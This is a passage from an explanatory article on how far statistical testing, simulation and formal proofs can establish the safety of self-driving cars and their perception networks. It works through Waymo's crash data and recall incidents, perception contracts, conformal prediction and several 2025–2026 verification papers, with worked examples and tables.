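The incidents also show how little a fleet's record can establish about one network. According to the June recall report, the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, which would be a planning fault, or failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception fault. A crash rate cannot distinguish between the two. It also reflects help from remote staff when a car's software is uncertain. If a detector got worse and the rest of the system compensated, the rate might not change.

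Software updates also limit the record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past mileage. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety, but it gives no guarantee for next month's release. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

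How quickly a fleet can check a new release depends on the type of harm. If the release had no more than two injury crashes in 1.7 million miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate was below the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in about three days. It would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release several times by then.

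Encounters with a rare condition have to be counted separately, because they can't be worked out from miles driven. Turning the 11 incidents into a failure rate, for example, requires the number of closures that the cars met. To show that the cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 independent closures without a failure. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so their encounters with one closure may not be independent. When three of them entered a single closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, the three entries were closer to one independent observation than to three.

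### Simulated drives

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more drives. A computer cluster could run 300 million without putting anyone at risk, and each failure gives engineers a case to study. The added assumption is that the software fails as often in the simulator as on the road. If the two rates differ by at most ε, then

failure rate on the road ≤ failure rate in simulation + ε.

Suppose a car fails in fewer than one in 100 million simulated drives, but developers know only that ε, the gap between the simulated and real failure rates, is at most one in 1,000. They can then guarantee only that the car's failure rate on the road is at most about one in 1,000. Showing that ε is much smaller by comparing simulated and real outcomes would take about as many real drives as testing the car directly. Developers can instead check the simulator's parts, such as its braking distances and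 sensor noise, but then they assume that they have checked every part that matters.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that people make, but because the set contains only crashes that human drivers had, it cannot reveal mistakes that software might make and people rarely do.

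### Rare events on purpose

Developers can also seek out the situations they are worried about. Suppose a fleet meets a lane closure on one drive in 1,000 and must not fail at closures on more than one drive in a million. Showing this through ordinary driving takes about 3 million drives without a failure. If the developers go looking for closures instead, 2,995 are enough, because

1/1,000 (drives with a closure) × 1/1,000 (failures per closure) = 1/1,000,000.

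This thousandfold reduction is the strongest argument for any of these methods, but it depends on two assumptions. The assumed frequency of closures is the easier one to check, because 30,000 ordinary drives should contain about 30 closures, enough for a usable estimate. If closures occur in one drive in 200 rather than one in 1,000, the risk is five times higher than calculated.

The harder assumption is that the test closures resemble those on the road. Staged closures, with evenly spaced cones and a crew that knows about the test, may be easier than a half-finished closure at night. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling at random from the road authority's list of planned works, although the list will omit emergency closures. The result still covers only the kind of event developers thought to look for.

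### Near misses

Near misses are far more frequent than crashes. If there is one crash for every 1,000 near misses, a fleet operator can estimate the crash rate from near misses with a small fraction of the mileage needed when counting crashes. This assumes that the ratio is known and stays the same for the new software.

Waymo's figures show the risk of taking the ratio from human drivers. One injury crash in 18 is serious in the human benchmark, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 182 injury crashes would give an estimate of ten serious ones, when there were about three. That estimate is too pessimistic, but the same method could as easily be too optimistic for software that rarely comes close to anyone but fails to brake when it does.

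Measuring the ratio for the new software runs into the original problem again. The 11 autumn incidents, none of which led to a collision, show only that fewer than 24% of such entries end in a collision, and even that bound holds only if the incidents are independent. Some analysts instead fit a curve to the smallest distances between road users and extrapolate to zero, where a crash occurs. This needs much less data, but the result depends on the shape assumed for the curve beyond the recorded distances, so the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

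### One condition at a time

Splitting the task by condition reduces the data needed only when it lets developers restrict the service. A company that excludes snow does not have to test in snow. A company that wants to drive in all 24 combinations of light, weather and speed from the earlier example, with a limit of one failure in 1,000 drives in each, needs 2,995 drives without a failure in each combination, or 71,880 in total. If the same limit applied only to all drives combined, it would need 2,995 in total.

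Waymo's evidence weakens quickly when its results are split by city. In Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would also have had none about 15% of the time.

Kaindl and Kramer propose using different models for different contexts, such as a Californian highway or an old Italian city. An extra layer would recognise the context and pick the model. Each model would have an applicability domain, within which its error rates must stay below set limits, and could return no answer outside it. Small samples from each context could then support a limited service. This also assumes that the extra layer recognises the context correctly, so its errors need a bound too. A robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would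 select the model for ordinary driving, whose guarantee does not apply there.

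## Can statistical guarantees and formal proofs be combined?

Engineers can only measure the error in a camera network's estimates, but they can write equations for the car's motion and for the controller that uses those estimates. Several research groups therefore use recorded data to bound the network's error, then prove that the car stays safe for every error within the bound.

### From an error bound to a safe drive

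Suppose a car uses a camera to stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so the car's centre can be up to 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane before its side crosses a line. A network estimates this offset x with an error v. Twice a second, the controller steers to remove a fifth of the estimated offset. Wind and road slope push the car sideways by w, which is at most 0.05 metres each time. The next offset is

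x − 0.2(x + v) + w = 0.8x − 0.2v + w.

The argument has three steps:

1. Bound the error. The developers record the largest error on each of 199 calibration drives and take the 190th smallest of these, say 0.4 metres. On a new drive, the error stays within 0.4 metres throughout with probability at least 95%.
2. Prove safety for every error within the bound. If the offset is at most 0.65 metres, the next one is at most 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.65 metres. A car that starts within 0.65 metres of the middle therefore stays there, whatever the sequence of errors.
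3. Combine the two. The car can leave its lane only if the error exceeds 0.4 metres at some moment. That happens with probability at most 5%, so the car stays in its lane for the whole drive with probability at least 95%.

The second step has no exceptions, so the 5% stays the same. If the limit on wind and slope were also a statistical estimate that failed on 1% of drives, the total would be 6%. The proof does not reduce the number of calibration drives needed.

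The calibration drives must use the finished controller, so the developers could count how often the car left its lane on them. If it never did, the binomial bound would put the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is stronger than 5%. The proof adds protection against unfamiliar patterns of error. Suppose a new road surface makes the network err to the left for a minute at a time, but never by more than 0.4 metres. The proof covers such drives, while the count gives no guarantee for them.

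### How much error can the controller tolerate?

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign sets limits on the perception system's error, which it calls a perception contract. According to Nautilus, the group first assumes that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception, then works out how much error the perception system introduces. If the error stays within the contract, the proof shows that the vehicle is safe. The article compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph, where a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit.

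In the lane example, the contract could allow errors of up to 0.6 metres, because the car would then stay within 0.85 metres of the middle. This limit on the error comes from the controller, not the calibration data, so developers can check it with the ordinary binomial test, counting a drive as a failure if the error ever exceeds the limit.

Mitra's group has proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft in this way. The proofs assume that the network meets the contract, and Mitra offers only a statistical guarantee that a given network does. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada tested the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief AI technologist, said that simulations with the group's algorithm had improved an aircraft's alignment before landing.

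Boeing also wanted a guarantee that the runway is free of obstacles. This is harder to express as a range of error, because an overlooked obstacle, like a missed pedestrian, has no estimated position.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract also gives no failure rate for the vehicle when the network violates the contract. In the lane example, an error of 0.7 metres on one frame would violate the contract, although the car would probably stay in its lane.

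### Separate bounds for separate places

A single error bound has to cover the places where the network performs worst. Suppose the lane network's errors reach 0.7 metres on bends. If that bound is used everywhere, the proof can only guarantee that the car stays within 0.95 metres of the lane's centre, which is not enough to keep it in the lane. With a separate bound of 0.3 metres on straights, the car enters a bend at most 0.55 metres off centre. It is still within 0.85 metres six steps later, so the proof holds for a bend that follows a long straight and takes up to three seconds to drive.

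The two bounds share the permitted failure probability. If each may fail on 2.5% of drives, the developers use the 195th smallest error for each instead of the 190th, and the total stays at 5%.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) automates this idea. A search algorithm divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and splits the failure probability among them. For each region, a run's nonconformity score is the largest error while the vehicle is in that region. The verification tool Verisig then computes reachable sets, which contain every state the vehicle could be in at each step if the errors stay within their bounds.

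They tested the method on two systems, each with 4,000 runs, half reserved for testing. The first, Mountain Car, is a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images that the researchers blurred. The second is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, and most of its large errors occur near the corner.

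The table compares the new method with the one by Cleaveland and colleagues, which sets a bound for each time step. The target coverage was 95% for both.

| System | Bounds set by | Total size of reachable sets | Closest possible approach to a wall | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Region (7) | 4.36 | – | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time step | 5.51 | – | 94.2% | 48 hours |
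| Racing car | Region (9) | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time step | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Using regions clearly helped on Mountain Car but took five times the computing time. With only two regions, the Mountain Car result was worse than the older method's. For the racing car, the gain was about one centimetre.

The result means that a new run of the racing car stays at least about 20 centimetres from the walls with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact, although they leave out tyre slip. The statistical part assumes that new runs use the same controller as the calibration runs, and start and unfold like them.

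The tool needed almost nine days to verify 50 steps, or five seconds, of driving. The controller always steers as far left or as far right as it can, and whenever the error bounds leave the direction uncertain, the tool has to follow both possibilities. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones. With at most 25 branches per step instead of 300, the computation took two days, but the guaranteed distance to the wall fell to 9 centimetres.

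### Measured error rates in place of bounds

Watson and colleagues measure how often the network makes each kind of mistake, whereas an error bound doesn't show which errors below it are more likely. They divide the vehicle's possible positions and headings into a finite number of states. For each state, they use labelled sensor readings to count how often the network reports each possible estimate. Together with the controller and the equations of motion, these frequencies form a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state in one step. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching a failure.

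Watson and colleagues' first test used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones, so they built a separate model for each kind of light. A failure means the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

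The table gives the highest possible failure probability over two periods of 20 steps. In each column, the aircraft starts in the stated position with probability at least 90%.

| Light in the two periods | Starts on the centreline, pointing straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
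| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% |

"On the centreline" here means within 1.6 metres of it, because the model does not distinguish smaller offsets. Because a single model covers all images, it does not show that the system works fairly well in bright light and very badly in the dark.

To combine periods, the method summarises each one as a vector b and a matrix A. The vector gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix gives the probability of ending in each other state without a failure. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the failure probability over two periods is

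x·b₁ + x·A₁·b₂.

The second term covers aircraft that survive the first period and fail in the second. Each summary needs to be computed only once and can be reused for any sequence of bright and dark periods. Computing all the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds.

If nobody knows the sequence in advance, a further proof rule applies. Suppose a condition on the starting state limits the failure probability in every kind of period to ε. Suppose also that every vehicle that survives a period meets the condition again at its end. Then the failure probability over k periods is at most

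1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, ε is 30.6%. The bound rises to 52% over two periods and 97% over ten, so it soon becomes useless.

The second test was a simulated racing car on a grid, with a network that reads 21 LiDAR measurements. If the car had at least a 90% probability of starting in the middle of the track and pointing forwards, its probability of failure was up to 6.9% over four successive right turns and up to 33.8% over four left turns. On straights, the calculated failure probability was zero for any number of segments. A designer could use such results to decide which turns need more training data. In this model, the controller always knows which kind of segment it is on.

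Watson and colleagues advise readers to take their error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. The calculation is exact, but it treats the measured frequencies as the true ones. The racing network's frequencies come from 1,000 simulated observations per state, and a mistake that never appears in them could still have a true rate of up to 0.3%. The calculated probability of zero for straights may depend on treating such a mistake as impossible.

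The model also treats the mistake at each step as a new random draw that depends only on the current state and conditions. A smudged lens would break this assumption by causing the same mistake for many steps in a row. The proof in the lane example doesn't need this assumption, because it holds for any sequence of errors within its bound.

### Conformal prediction inside a verification tool

Conformal prediction can also replace part of the proof when a network is too large for an exact verification tool. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this to semantic segmentation networks, which assign a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Its network for CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, has 12.5 million parameters and outputs about 8.3 million numbers per image.

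They ask which pixels keep their label when a photograph changes within stated limits. In one series of tests, the change darkens some of the brighter pixels. The method has four steps:

1. It draws 4,000 altered versions of the photograph at random, runs the network on each and compresses the outputs. It then takes their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.
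2. It draws another 8,000 altered versions and moves each compressed output to the nearest point of that region. The difference between the original and the moved output is the error.
3. It uses the second-largest of the 8,000 errors to widen the region.
4. For each pixel, it compares the possible scores of the labels. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

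The widened region contains the output for at least 99.9% of altered versions, with 99.7% confidence. The confidence level comes from the binomial formula for test drives.

The analysis took 18 minutes on average for the CamVid network. A simpler version, with 921 calibration samples and 99% coverage, took 3.5 minutes for a network with 66 million parameters on Cityscapes, another street dataset. An earlier method, which analyzed a small substitute network exactly, ran out of time or memory on changes of this size.

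Several of the same researchers develop NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 verification competition. NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation. If it finds none, it normally computes reachable sets, starting with rough ones and refining them. For larger networks, it can use conformal prediction instead. NNV came fifth of seven tools, finding 354 counterexamples and reporting 747 properties as true in the regular track.

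Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a correct "true" scored the same whether it came from a proof or a statistical method, and the count of 747 does not separate the two. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim that a property was false only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. A wrong "true" from a statistical method could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

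### Randomly darkened photographs are not traffic

Hashemi and colleagues can justify their guarantee better in one respect than a carmaker using recorded drives can, because they choose the distribution of altered images and draw every sample from it independently. This makes the samples exchangeable by design.

The 99.9% applies only to the distribution of random changes that the method samples from. If the method darkens each selected pixel by its own random amount, it will almost never darken one whole side of a pedestrian, as a real shadow does. A label could hold under 99.9% of the random changes and still fail whenever the setting sun casts such a shadow.

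Suppose one altered image in a billion makes the network fail to detect a pedestrian. A sample of 8,000 altered images would have a more than 99.999% chance of containing none of these failures. The statistical guarantee would still be correct, because it allows for failures on up to 0.1% of altered images. An exact verification tool could not prove that the network always detects the pedestrian, because the claim would be false.

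### Is it still verification?

Lindemann and colleagues use the term "formal verification" in the title of their survey of conformal methods. Lindemann also co-authored the segmentation paper, where the approach is called "probabilistic verification". The method comes with a theorem and a stated failure probability, and it works on networks for which exact tools give no answer, but Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no deterministic guarantee.

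In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the word "verification" even more loosely. Their software switches from an ordinary controller to a learned safe one when a calibrated estimate of safety falls too low. Because the switching changes where the vehicle goes, it can make the first calibration invalid, so they run the finished system on new trajectories and calibrate again. They call this second calibration "safety verification", but it is a statistical test of complete runs, with no proof that covers every possible error.

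Bensalem and colleagues also accept statistical methods as a kind of verification, alongside methods that give deterministic guarantees. They distinguish a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers find a definite boundary within which the system is safe, from a "probabilistic" view, in which engineers estimate how likely failures are. They favour the probabilistic view for complex systems with AI, because the boundary is too hard to determine.

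They are stricter about what the probability must refer to, and define a network's error by weighting each input by how likely it is to occur in operation. An error rate over randomly darkened photographs does not meet that standard. They conclude that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for such systems.

If formal verification means a proof for every input in a stated set, the second step of the lane example qualifies, but the segmentation result does not. This difference matters in a safety case because a reader may take "verified" to mean that no counterexample exists.

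Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study methods that simulate a system from random starting points to estimate where it can end up. Such a method may guarantee that its estimate misses at most 0.1% of outcomes, but those outcomes can be far from all the others. For example, a car might finish within half a metre of its lane's centre in 999 of 1,000 simulated runs and in the oncoming lane in the remaining one.

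Liu and colleagues therefore ask how many samples it takes to estimate the whole set of outcomes to within a distance r. They assume that the set of starting points has no thin spikes, that no part of it is sampled too rarely, and that nearby runs separate at a limited rate L. Let n be the number of variables that describe the system, T the duration of a run, R the size of the set of starting points and δ the permitted chance of failure. In the worst case, every method based on independent samples needs at least

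N = (1/2) × (R e^(LT) / 2r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)).

If r is a tenth of R, LT is 1 and δ is 5%, this gives about 210 samples for two variables, 39,000 for four and 7.3 million for six. Doubling the duration raises the six-variable figure to about 2.9 billion. The theorem does not cover methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones. In the researchers' experiments, such a method needed fewer samples, but the number still grew in the same way as variables were added.

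Geng and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they need samples only to bound the size of the perception error, and they then use that bound to prove where the vehicle can go. The proof does not cover runs in which the error exceeds the bound. With a 95% guarantee, that may be one run in 20, and the racing car could hit the wall in those runs.
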